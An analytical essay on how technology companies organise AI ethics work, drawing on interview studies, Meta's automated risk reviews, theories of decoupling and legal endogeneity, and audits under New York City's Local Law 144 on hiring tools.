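OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026 without a public announcement, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Bakalar, formerly chief ethicist at Meta, had joined in August 2025 and worked mainly on ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI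 had not replaced her.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams build ethical considerations into model development. Bakalar had similarly said at a recent conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should have a single person as its moral centre, though her own job was to lead the work. A company can ask all its staff to think about ethics and also employ someone to notice when they haven't.

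If OpenAI's description is accurate, its arrangement is close to what the critics recommend, because the people who train the models consider ethical questions while they can still change the models, and they don't have to send those questions to a lawyer first. The Financial Times did not report that any of Bakalar's work had gone to legal or compliance staff, so the departure is poor evidence that OpenAI treats ethics as a compliance matter.

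Outsiders can hardly check such a description, because the spokesperson named no person who would settle a disputed question and no record that would show how the teams had settled one. Some questions also don't fit any research team well. A product manager at a company without an ethicist might wonder whether a voice feature encourages bereaved users to treat it as a dead relative. The manager could take this to the safety researchers, the lawyers or the policy staff, and would probably choose whichever office had been helpful before. The privacy managers in the earlier interviews ended up with their ethics teams this way.

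### Automated review at Meta

For years, teams of reviewers at Meta checked new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before launch to see whether they could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. The automation would extend to important updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people can share content.

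According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, the product team fills in a questionnaire, and the system uses the answers to assess the risks. Meta said that people would still handle complex cases, that it would automate only "low risks", and that products in the European Union would go through a separate process. If both the 90% figure and Meta's assurance are correct, as many as nine in ten assessments must be low-risk. They may well be, since a company of that size makes many small changes. But a person or program must first sort the low risks from the others, and a mistake there could keep a serious case from human reviewers.

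A questionnaire also records only what the product team knows and thinks worth reporting. Nobody at the imaginary chatbot company designed the reply to "goodnight", so if the team were asked whether the latest version added any feature that discourages users from leaving, it would honestly answer no. A human reviewer might make the same mistake, but could also open the chatbot late at night and try to end a conversation. An automated reviewer could do this too if the company gave it access to the product and told it to look for such problems. Current AI systems can do much more than review a questionnaire, so limiting them to one is a design choice.

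Meta has had to conduct privacy reviews of product updates since 2012 under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. Meta's process also covers toxic content, which goes beyond privacy, so it seems to have combined a legal duty with wider ethical checks, much as ethics staff elsewhere add questions to a privacy form. Automating the whole process affects both parts, but a regulator requires the privacy reviews.

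People who know this kind of work disagreed about Meta's plan. One told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will have to use more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time, but that the systems need human checks. A former Meta executive warned of "creating higher risks". Meta said that language models were beginning to perform better than people in "select policy areas", and that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme. Meta published the performance claim in support of its own plan, and the claim covers only some areas. Even in those areas, a model that applies a policy more consistently than a person does might still miss a harm that the policy leaves out.

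Automation could help ethics reviews happen earlier. A product team might wait weeks for a human reviewer, but it could submit a rough idea to an automated one on the day someone thinks of it and again after every change. Whether teams do this depends on when the company requires the questionnaire. If they complete it just before release, the review will be faster but still late.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in the organisation that carried out its risk reviews and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual work. The company still needs experienced people for the complex cases it promised to leave to human judgement. Those people may also write and correct the automated system's criteria, and if Meta keeps too few of them, they will have little time to look for harms that no product team has reported.

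## Why companies organise the work this way

Privacy offices often took on ethical questions without anyone deciding that they should. This happened because of how technology companies work more generally: who controls a product's budget, what the company measures, when it wants to ship and which duties it can be fined for neglecting.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the Stanford brief on AI principles, gives the fullest account of these features. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars, where they saw how people in the field present their work, but they did not observe product teams. The interviewees' employers had from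 about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of staff, so the study leaves out start-ups. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

Ali and colleagues found three barriers to ethics work. Companies organise their work around product launches, make decisions using metrics that hardly capture ethics work, and reorganise so often that ethics staff lose the contacts they depend on. As a result, the researchers argue, whoever raises an ethical question bears the risk of doing so.

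### Advice without authority

In the companies described in these interviews, product managers hold most of the power because they control money and time. An ethics worker who finds a flaw in a dataset needs money to buy a new one or to have people relabel the old one. If the company has set nothing aside for this, the ethics worker has to ask the product team to pay for it from the project budget, even though the work may delay the team's product.

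Ethics workers therefore rely on persuasion. One, whom the researchers call Dave, found out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting any results to it. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. These tactics work on some teams but not others, so whether an ethical question gets addressed depends partly on who runs the product. When persuasion fails, the ethics worker needs a senior executive to step in. Morgan, a former ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to get in the way of a colleague's launch.

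Siva, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team. He told the researchers that small teams could not audit every product, that each product team had its own standards, and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He did have a point about team size. At Google, a team of about 30 ethics reviewers can only have covered a small part of what the company was building.

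Companies also have a business reason to leave the decision with the product team. A product manager is responsible for the revenue and the release date. A reviewer with a veto would be blamed for a harmful launch but get no credit for a profitable one, and so might block too many launches. A product manager's incentives are also lopsided, because the credit for a launch comes at once, while any harm may appear after the manager has moved to another project.

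A few interviewees worked at companies that had changed the arrangement. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use".

### What the metrics leave out

Many technology companies guide their work with a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, from which teams derive their own targets. Suppose the imaginary chatbot company retrains its model to let users say goodnight, and average daily use falls from 50 minutes to 45. Everyone with access to the company's dashboard can see the 10% fall within days. The dashboard doesn't show the benefits, which are that some people sleep better or don't come to depend on the chatbot. To detect them, the company would have to keep some users on the old model and survey both groups for months, but product goals run for only two weeks to three months.

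An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had the job of finding evidence of this kind at a company whose business depended on engagement. To justify reducing engagement, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing its users down, whereas people who wanted to increase engagement could point to the metric. James saw no proof that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems did little to help him look for it.

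Ethics staff have tried to get a metric of their own, but many ethical questions don't have one. When one of them recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. Deng and colleagues found more progress with documentation. In several recent studies, good documentation for evaluating models had become part of some practitioners' performance targets.

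This preference for what a manager can count also appears outside the large American companies. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who worked on responsible AI in Switzerland or advised companies about it, then held a workshop with 13 participants. They argue that organisations prefer to tackle problems they can observe, because managers can demonstrate success and be rewarded for it. If so, ethics work will drift towards questions that can be answered with a document or a test, which compliance teams already know how to handle.

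### Launch dates, staff and money

Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, according to Ali and colleagues. Product teams were seldom hostile to ethics staff. One former ethics worker, Sam, recalled teams that were open to her suggestions but said they had to get to launch. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that spends three months studying a product's effects may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Ethics staff experience the deadlines directly, but they mostly have to infer how much competition explains them.

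Complaints that ethics work gets low priority appear in more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. This is a count of papers, not companies, and many of the interviewees wanted more resources for their own work. But the same complaint appears from the earliest studies in 2019 to those of 2025, and the review describes the shortages in detail.

Companies assign software engineers to core model development first, which leaves few for fairness testing. Designers, user researchers and policy specialists are scarce, and their jobs are often insecure. Ethics staff usually have to work within schedules and budgets that product teams have already set. In studies from 2024 and 2025, some said they had time only for superficial bias checks. Others said colleagues avoided the work in favour of better-resourced projects. Many who stayed feared their reviews would become box-ticking.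 A shortage of time can cause this even when no lawyers are involved, because a form may be all a team can finish before launch.

Start-ups find it even harder to support this work, partly because they usually lack the dedicated responsible AI teams that large companies can afford. A consultant who spoke to Ali and colleagues partly blamed venture capital, because it can fund a product's release, and so allow it to cause harm, before anyone has shown a need for it.

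Even established organisations may set no money aside for responsible AI. Viganò and colleagues found that their interviewees raised economic problems more than any other kind, and that companies often had no dedicated budget or underestimated the cost. One interviewee admitted that a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around the checks.

### Divided responsibility

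Engineers divide large systems into components so that each team can do its work without understanding the rest. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed engineers about AI systems built this way. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus argue that engineers take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may overlook harms elsewhere in the supply chain.

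At the chatbot company, one team follows instructions to mark long conversations as good. A second trains the model on those marks, a third filters out forbidden content, and a fourth builds the app. An outside supplier provided the base model. They can all pass their own tests, yet the finished chatbot still answers "goodnight" with a question. This behaviour comes from how their work combines, and no team is responsible for that.

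*No One to Blame* (2026) describes the same problem inside organisations, where so many roles and teams share responsibility that nobody is answerable for a bad outcome. It cites Widder and Nafus for this, so it adds little independent evidence, and the interviews with ethics staff add more. Some product teams in the study by Ali and colleagues regarded ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, who knew the model less well. Creating a responsible AI team can therefore give everybody else a reason to stop thinking about harm. Viganò and colleagues found a different version of the problem in Switzerland, where legal, IT and digital responsibility teams usually shared the work and top managers took little part.

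Frequent reorganisations make it harder still to find out who is responsible. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not learn enough about earlier projects to avoid repeating them. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies to ask about responsible AI. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Product managers who don't know that such a team exists will not consult it early. The sample is tiny and made up of personal contacts, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence from the people who are supposed to ask ethics staff for help.

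### The cost to individuals

When no rule requires a product team to stop, someone has to object in person. That person's promotion may depend on the same launch dates and metrics as everyone else's. Sam said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because he expected to have to act as the whistle-blower, without protection, if a serious problem came up close to launch.

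Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a woman of colour who had worked at several technology companies, said that people who had faced discrimination themselves were often the most committed to the work and felt they had to speak up. Several participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. Fear also affected the study. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, so the results may well leave out the people with the most to lose. Four of those who took part refused to be recorded.

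Much of this work is unpaid. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 people who described themselves as advocates of responsible AI, 16 of them at one unnamed company that also employs two of the researchers. Only eight had the work in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised concerns as they came up in their ordinary jobs.

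The advocates faced five difficulties. Colleagues did not know about responsible AI, could not see how it applied to their own product, or saw the advocates as opponents. Even willing teams were often unsure whether a product raised a concern, or what to do about it if it did. The advocates responded much as Kate had, by avoiding the vocabulary of ethics and appealing to what colleagues already valued. One told a product team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential e-mails was already a mitigation. The approach did not always work. When another advocate presented a business case about what customers wanted, the executive took it as an accusation of racism.

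Repeated refusals wore the advocates down. One had started working mainly with colleagues who already cared about ethics, because arguing with the others was draining. Ali and colleagues also found that ethics staff withdrew from indifferent teams. This makes sense for a tired employee, but the teams least interested in ethics then get the least advice.

Duran and colleagues relied on advocates' accounts of their own work and did not check whether any product had changed. They also did their interviews when the American political climate was more favourable to responsible AI, and they warn that advocacy may have changed since.

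### Why legal duties get funded

Suppose two managers at the chatbot company each ask to hire one more person. The first needs someone to run the crisis protocol and count referrals, and can name the statute, the deadline and the penalties for breaking the law. The second wants to find out whether heavy users are becoming lonelier, and can say only that the research might find a problem. An executive with money for one post will probably choose the first, even if the question about loneliness matters more to users.

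Deng and colleagues found that ethics practitioners often cite regulatory risk to win support, and that this works particularly well in companies where legal and compliance departments already have attention and resources. Practitioners also cite upcoming laws, as they did with the EU's AI Act.

Law also influences what practitioners care about. Practitioners in four studies in the review were asked to rank their concerns, and each time they put privacy above others such as fairness, transparency and safety. Deng and colleagues connect this with the privacy laws that companies already have to follow. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics more seriously, especially if it came with financial penalties. Some wanted legal standards to settle questions they were having to answer alone. The interviewees also worried about crude rules, such as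 one that would make every platform collect demographic data.

Companies do not always commit enough money or skill to meeting their legal duties. The few available studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

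Hiring may be moving in the same direction as budgets. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig reports that ethics roles, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. By then, technical roles focused on compliance and regulation made up 66%. In the article, published by the non-profit All Tech Is Human, Donig does not explain how the jobs were found or classified. The figures also seem to conflict with the growth in specialist posts that Deng and colleagues describe. Both accounts could be right if companies now hire engineers to test for bias under job titles that Donig counts as technical.

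### Decoupling and the beliefs behind it

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a general explanation for policies that have little effect on daily work. Outsiders expect an organisation to take some value seriously, so it adopts formal structures to show that it does. But its core work has different demands, and managers avoid looking closely at whether the structures affect it. This is called decoupling, and it can happen without anyone lying. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school where the principal introduces a plan to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

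Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described two forms of decoupling in 2012. Staff may ignore a policy, or they may follow it faithfully even though it does little to achieve its intended outcome. The second form becomes more common as outsiders demand transparency, because an ignored policy then looks like a moral failure. It is also more likely where outcomes are hard to measure, as they are in ethics work.

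The theory predicts that companies will respond to outside pressure first with ethics principles and roles, and then, under closer scrutiny, with procedures that staff actually follow, while their products change much less. It also predicts that companies will keep ethics work in separate units and repeatedly reform it. Early studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found a gap between principles and daily work, while later ones describe compulsory checklists and internal audits, as the theory predicts. Google's repeated moves of its responsibility staff also fit, though technology companies often reorganise most departments. Nearly all the review's evidence is about what people do at work, so it cannot show whether products stayed much the same.

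In Ali and colleagues' study, participants sometimes got products changed, so the researchers do not think ethics work in these companies is a sham. But success was inconsistent and depended on individuals.

The theory explains little about why a particular company resists. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and danah boyd point to three beliefs common in technology companies. Technological solutionism is the belief that problems have technical fixes, so an engineer who holds it will want a toolkit and a threshold. Meritocracy is the belief that talented people have earned the right to judge for themselves, which makes review by outsiders seem unnecessary. Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market should decide what a company does, so ethics staff have to show that a safer product will sell.

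Siva's trust in each team's own standards sounds like the second belief, and the advocates who presented user trust as a competitive advantage were adapting to the third. But people can behave this way without holding these beliefs. An engineer with a week left before launch will ask for a threshold whatever they think about technology.

### Whether engineers lack knowledge or concern

A simpler explanation is that the people who build AI products don't know enough about ethics, or don't care. If so, companies should spend their money on training, which would achieve more than giving ethics staff more authority.

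More than 120 papers in the review found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise or training for it. More authority would not have helped them do the work well. In a 2022 study, some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. This often fails because other data, such as part-time work or a career break, can indicate sex. It also prevents the team from checking whether the model treats men and women differently. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify the model.

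The strongest recent evidence for the opposite view comes from *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026), an analysis of interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. All the participants recognised harms but had little power to prevent them, which the paper calls "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to implement, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026).

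Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins name five causes. Engineers work far from the people who use their product, companies hand ethics over to tools and checkboxes, leaders reward speed over rigour, and commercial pressure weakens good intentions over time. Companies also ask engineers to make ethical judgements for which they have no training. This last cause fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that more ethics training will not fix the problem. Training alone may not be enough, but the lack of it is one of the five causes the paper gives.

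The study is a preprint, and neither its abstract nor the university's announcement gives the number of interviewees. People who agree to a long interview about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Several studies of Asian practitioners in the review found enthusiasm for technical progress and little interest in responsible AI, and often linked this to companies that put innovation first.

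*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, gives a less bleak picture of their power. About 25% of those who saw ethical issues in their own software said they could rarely or never intervene, and 61% felt that their opinions on such issues were valued. But practitioners who feel able to intervene may not get the product changed. Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues, which fits Ayesha's remark about who speaks up.

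Changes over time offer a rough test of the two explanations. Between 2019 and 2022, studies often found developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Later studies found much wider awareness, but complaints that ethics was a low priority continued. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, those complaints should have faded. Ethics specialists, who know the subject best, report the same trouble with budgets and launch dates as everyone else.

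Lack of skill is hard to separate from lack of support, because a company that gives ethics work low priority is unlikely to spend much time or money on training. The Manchester researchers now plan a larger survey, which could reach engineers who would not volunteer for an interview about ethics.

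## What changes when an ethical question is handled as a compliance question

A privacy manager who hears about the chatbot's reply to "goodnight" may consider only whether the law permits the company to use stored conversations. If it does, the manager closes the file and has done the job properly, even though nobody has decided whether the chatbot should be keeping anxious people awake.

People can narrow an ethical question to a compliance question without acting in bad faith. The change is hard to detect afterwards because the file contains only the narrower question and a correct answer to it. Most of what outsiders know about such cases comes from ethics staff who remember what they originally wanted to ask.

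### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat and colleagues use the term "minimum viable ethics" to describe what they found in their interviews, adapting it from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a piece of software that a company can usefully release. It means ethics work confined to what regulation, product quality or a public crisis will justify. Ethics staff used those three arguments to persuade product teams, and the researchers cite eight of their 26 participants for the view that a concern outside all three had little chance of success.

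A product manager who worked on fairness said that if an issue carried no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fixing it would badly hurt the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." This was the worst case, and companies might still fix a lawful harm if doing so hurt results less. But at a company that measures success in minutes of use, a change that let users go to bed earlier would hurt results.

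The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for questions about the companion chatbot:

| Question | What could justify the work | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the crisis protocol work? | State law | Funded, at least as far as the law requires |
| Does the chatbot misremember what users told it? | Product quality | Funded, because users complain |
| Does it serve speakers of a minority language worse? | Product quality, but for few users | Hard to justify |
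| Does it encourage delusions? | A crisis, once a case reaches the newspapers | Funded after the harm |
| Are heavy users becoming lonelier? | None of the three | Unlikely to start |

The product-quality argument is weaker when a problem affects fewer people, as the forecast for the minority language shows. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues about a plan to promote better local content for civic life, which the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its main targets. But during crises such as elections or public unrest, ethics staff could change models with much less argument, and one engineer's emergency work on sensitive content grew into a lasting project.

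Legal duties also affect what ethics staff work on. Three participants were frustrated that their teams had shifted much of their effort to compliance, leaving too few resources for explainability (helping people understand why a model produced a result) and user agency (giving them control over it). One had worked on explainability before the change and said the team now did the right thing for the business, but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". The loss would matter to users, since Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 survey in which the American public gave transparency a higher priority than AI practitioners did.

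Three people are too few to show that compliance generally drives out explainability, and later research partly contradicts them. The review by Deng and colleagues includes several studies published since 2023 that describe explainability becoming a routine part of development. Practitioners in Germany said their companies had formal requirements for it, partly because of regulation and partly because clients wanted it. Compliance can therefore support explainability where a law or contract requires it. The review reports no similar progress on user agency, although some designers have drawn on user research to give users more control over a model's output.

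Compliance can also replace one harm with another. Ahlawat and colleagues report that some companies reduced their own risk by blocking or changing outputs that contained certain identity terms, which can erase mention of the people those terms describe. The chatbot company could make the same mistake if it blocked all talk of being gay because its lawyers worried about sexual content reaching children. The filter would reduce that risk, but it would also stop a forty-year-old from talking about coming out.

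### Checking the procedure instead of the result

Companies teach staff to think about ethics partly through procedures. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had developed responsible AI training, at 16 organisations. All seven researchers have worked in industry research, so they know this training first-hand.

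Much of the training explained how to use a toolkit or pass the company's own review. One educator compared the work to a daily team meeting, where the test is "did we do the process?" rather than how many problems the team found or fixed. Another recalled that employees knew their company had AI principles but could not name one. Practitioners often wanted the training to be even more procedural. They knew they had to pass a review, so they asked educators to tell them exactly what to do.

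That request is reasonable from someone with a deadline, and a procedure can reliably get a busy team to do something it would otherwise forget. The educators objected that a procedure covers only the harms its designers thought of. They worried that very precise instructions would encourage a "tick box" attitude, when the right answer depends on the product and who uses it. Some wanted small classes where people could argue about such cases, but their companies preferred short courses that thousands of employees could take alone.

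The researchers did not follow anyone back to work, so the interviews don't show that procedural training produces worse products. However, Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which practitioners feared that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise instead of a reason to think. Elsewhere, the review counts the same documentation as progress.

### Symbolic compliance and ethics washing

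Symbolic compliance is a form of decoupling that involves a legal duty. A company adopts the policies, job roles and paperwork that a law suggests but doesn't change its practice. The chatbot company would be complying symbolically if it published a crisis protocol, put someone in charge of it and trained the staff, but never checked whether the chatbot still followed the protocol three hours into a conversation. Everyone involved might sincerely believe that users were safe.

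Critics use the term "ethics washing" when a company or government talks about ethics to gain a reputation that its conduct does not deserve, or to put off regulation. In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it to the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped to write. He complained that the expert group, in which industry was heavily represented, had dropped its "red lines", which would have ruled out some uses of AI altogether.

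Ethics washing and symbolic compliance can occur separately. A company can keep an empty protocol and never advertise it, or boast about its principles in an area where no law applies. To prove ethics washing, a critic has to compare what the company told the public with what it did, whereas proving symbolic compliance means finding out whether the procedure achieves the law's purpose. A critic who calls a compliance department "ethics washing" because its forms achieve little confuses the two and accuses its staff of dishonesty without proof.

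### Legal endogeneity

Symbolic compliance would be a smaller problem if regulators and judges always recognized it. According to the theory of legal endogeneity, they may not, because they come to accept companies' own procedures as what the law requires. On this account, companies also help to make the law, which lawyers usually think of as acting on companies from outside.

Suppose a legislature tells chatbot companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent dependence. The process would then run as follows:

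1. The law is vague. It does not define dependence or say which steps are reasonable.
2. Companies fill the gap. One company's lawyers decide that a reminder to take a break every three hours is a reasonable step. Other companies copy it, and consultants recommend it.
3. The regulator, which has no standard of its own, mentions the reminder in its guidance as an example of good practice.
4. A user sues. The judge observes that the company followed accepted practice and rules in its favour, without asking whether reminders make anyone less dependent.

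Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed the theory from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers and judges to settle much of what that meant. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman and four colleagues analysed about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 for *When Organizations Rule* (2011). Over time, judges more often mentioned these arrangements, treated them as relevant to whether an employer had discriminated, and deferred to them without examining whether they worked. In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures.

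This is stronger evidence than most of what exists on AI ethics, because it comes from what judges wrote rather than from anyone's memory. But judges could be right to trust a procedure that does prevent discrimination, and court opinions alone cannot show how often they trusted one that didn't.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy in *Industry Unbound* (2021). Ahlawat and colleagues summarise one of his examples. Under European law, a company needs one of six grounds to process personal data, and one of these is its own "legitimate interests". The law gives little detail about what these are, so the company's own lawyers and privacy staff are the first to decide. They produce assessments and policies, which regulators may then treat as evidence that the company has complied. Waldman also argues that companies keep privacy staff so far from product decisions that even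 committed staff end up supporting data collection.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had come to a more favourable view in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States and Europe. They argued that vague law, combined with a regulator willing to act, could give these officers more power, because executives needed someone who could predict what the regulator would object to. Precise rules, they argued, were more likely to produce box-ticking. The disagreement comes partly from whom the researchers interviewed. Waldman had interviewed engineers and designers for an earlier article and found that the privacy officers' ideas had rarely reached them, so the two accounts could both be accurate for the people interviewed.

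Courts do not always defer to companies' readings of the law, either. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected Meta's argument that its legitimate interests allowed it to personalise advertising without users' consent. Meta had relied on its own reading of "legitimate interests", the phrase in Waldman's example, and the court adopted a stricter one. But the ruling came five years after the law began to apply, and most companies' readings never reach a court.

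Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that AI policy is also subject to legal endogeneity, in which companies interpret what a law requires and courts come to accept that interpretation. Their interviews support the claim about companies, since ethics staff took guidance from lawyers on what the rules would require. Few AI-specific laws are old enough to have produced rulings, so the interviews cannot show that courts accept companies' interpretations.

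### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, long enough for researchers to examine its results. Employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tools. The law applies to employers and not to the technology companies that build the software, so its results are better evidence of how organisations respond to a duty than of how products are designed.

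The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. If a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply.

The law is vague about which tools it covers. Under the city's rules, it applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how they describe their decisions.

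For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

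The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said they had decided that the law did not cover them. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit was required. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

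Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest that a lawyer may advise an employer that leaving the audit unpublished is the smaller risk. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or at most $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help the person suing. If so, a comparison of legal costs has replaced the ethical question of whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

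For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later tried to collect every audit made public up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this contradicts the earlier count less than it seems to, but it shows that employers quite often publish unfavourable results.

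The audits were often poor. One type used scores for imaginary applicants that the auditor had generated at random, which cannot show how a tool treats real ones. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little of its own. A more common problem, found in 83% of audits, was that the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool had selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. Putting all the missing applicants in one group is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants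 resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Some companies nevertheless made confident claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit apparently did not say how many applicants were in each group. The thin audit looks like symbolic compliance, while the claim based on it is closer to ethics washing.

The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same 32. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department.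 It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Local Law 144 fits the first half of the theory of legal endogeneity well. The law was vague, employers supplied their own reading of it, and for two years the regulator mostly let that reading stand. But the regulator tolerated the reading without adopting it as the standard, and no court appears to have treated one of these audits as proof that an employer did not discriminate. Employers in Edelman's cases were keen to have procedures because these protected them in court. A New York audit may instead expose an employer to liability, and many employers have apparently gone without one.

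The regulator may also be getting stricter. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement of the city's consumer and worker laws under a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. Stricter enforcement could produce more and better audits, but it would not make an employer fix a biased tool, because the audit law requires only measurement and disclosure. Ahlawat and colleagues similarly found that ethics staff inside technology companies could get a problem measured far more easily than fixed.

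### Compliance-based and values-based programmes

Business ethics researchers compared rules with values long before companies had AI ethics teams. In 1991, American sentencing guidelines began to offer lower fines to convicted companies that had an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime, and many companies set one up. In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School distinguished two kinds of programme. A compliance-based programme, usually run by lawyers, aims to prevent illegal conduct through rules, monitoring and punishment. A values-based programme (Paine's word was "integrity") also has rules, but managers lead it, and it aims to build the company's chosen values into ordinary decisions about matters such as targets and pay.

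Paine's best-known example was the car-repair business of the retailer Sears. In 1992, customers and officials accused it of selling unnecessary repairs. Management had given staff sales quotas and paid some of them by commission. A rule against cheating would have left those pressures in place. Similarly, a crisis protocol would not change the chatbot company's target for minutes of use.

Paine used cases chosen to illustrate an argument. Linda Treviño and three colleagues tested the question more broadly in *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), a survey of more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. Employees who saw their company's programme as based on values reported less misconduct, more awareness of ethical issues and more willingness to ask for advice or deliver bad news. Programmes that employees saw as based on compliance were also linked to better results,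 but less strongly. The results were worst where employees thought the programme existed to protect top management from blame.

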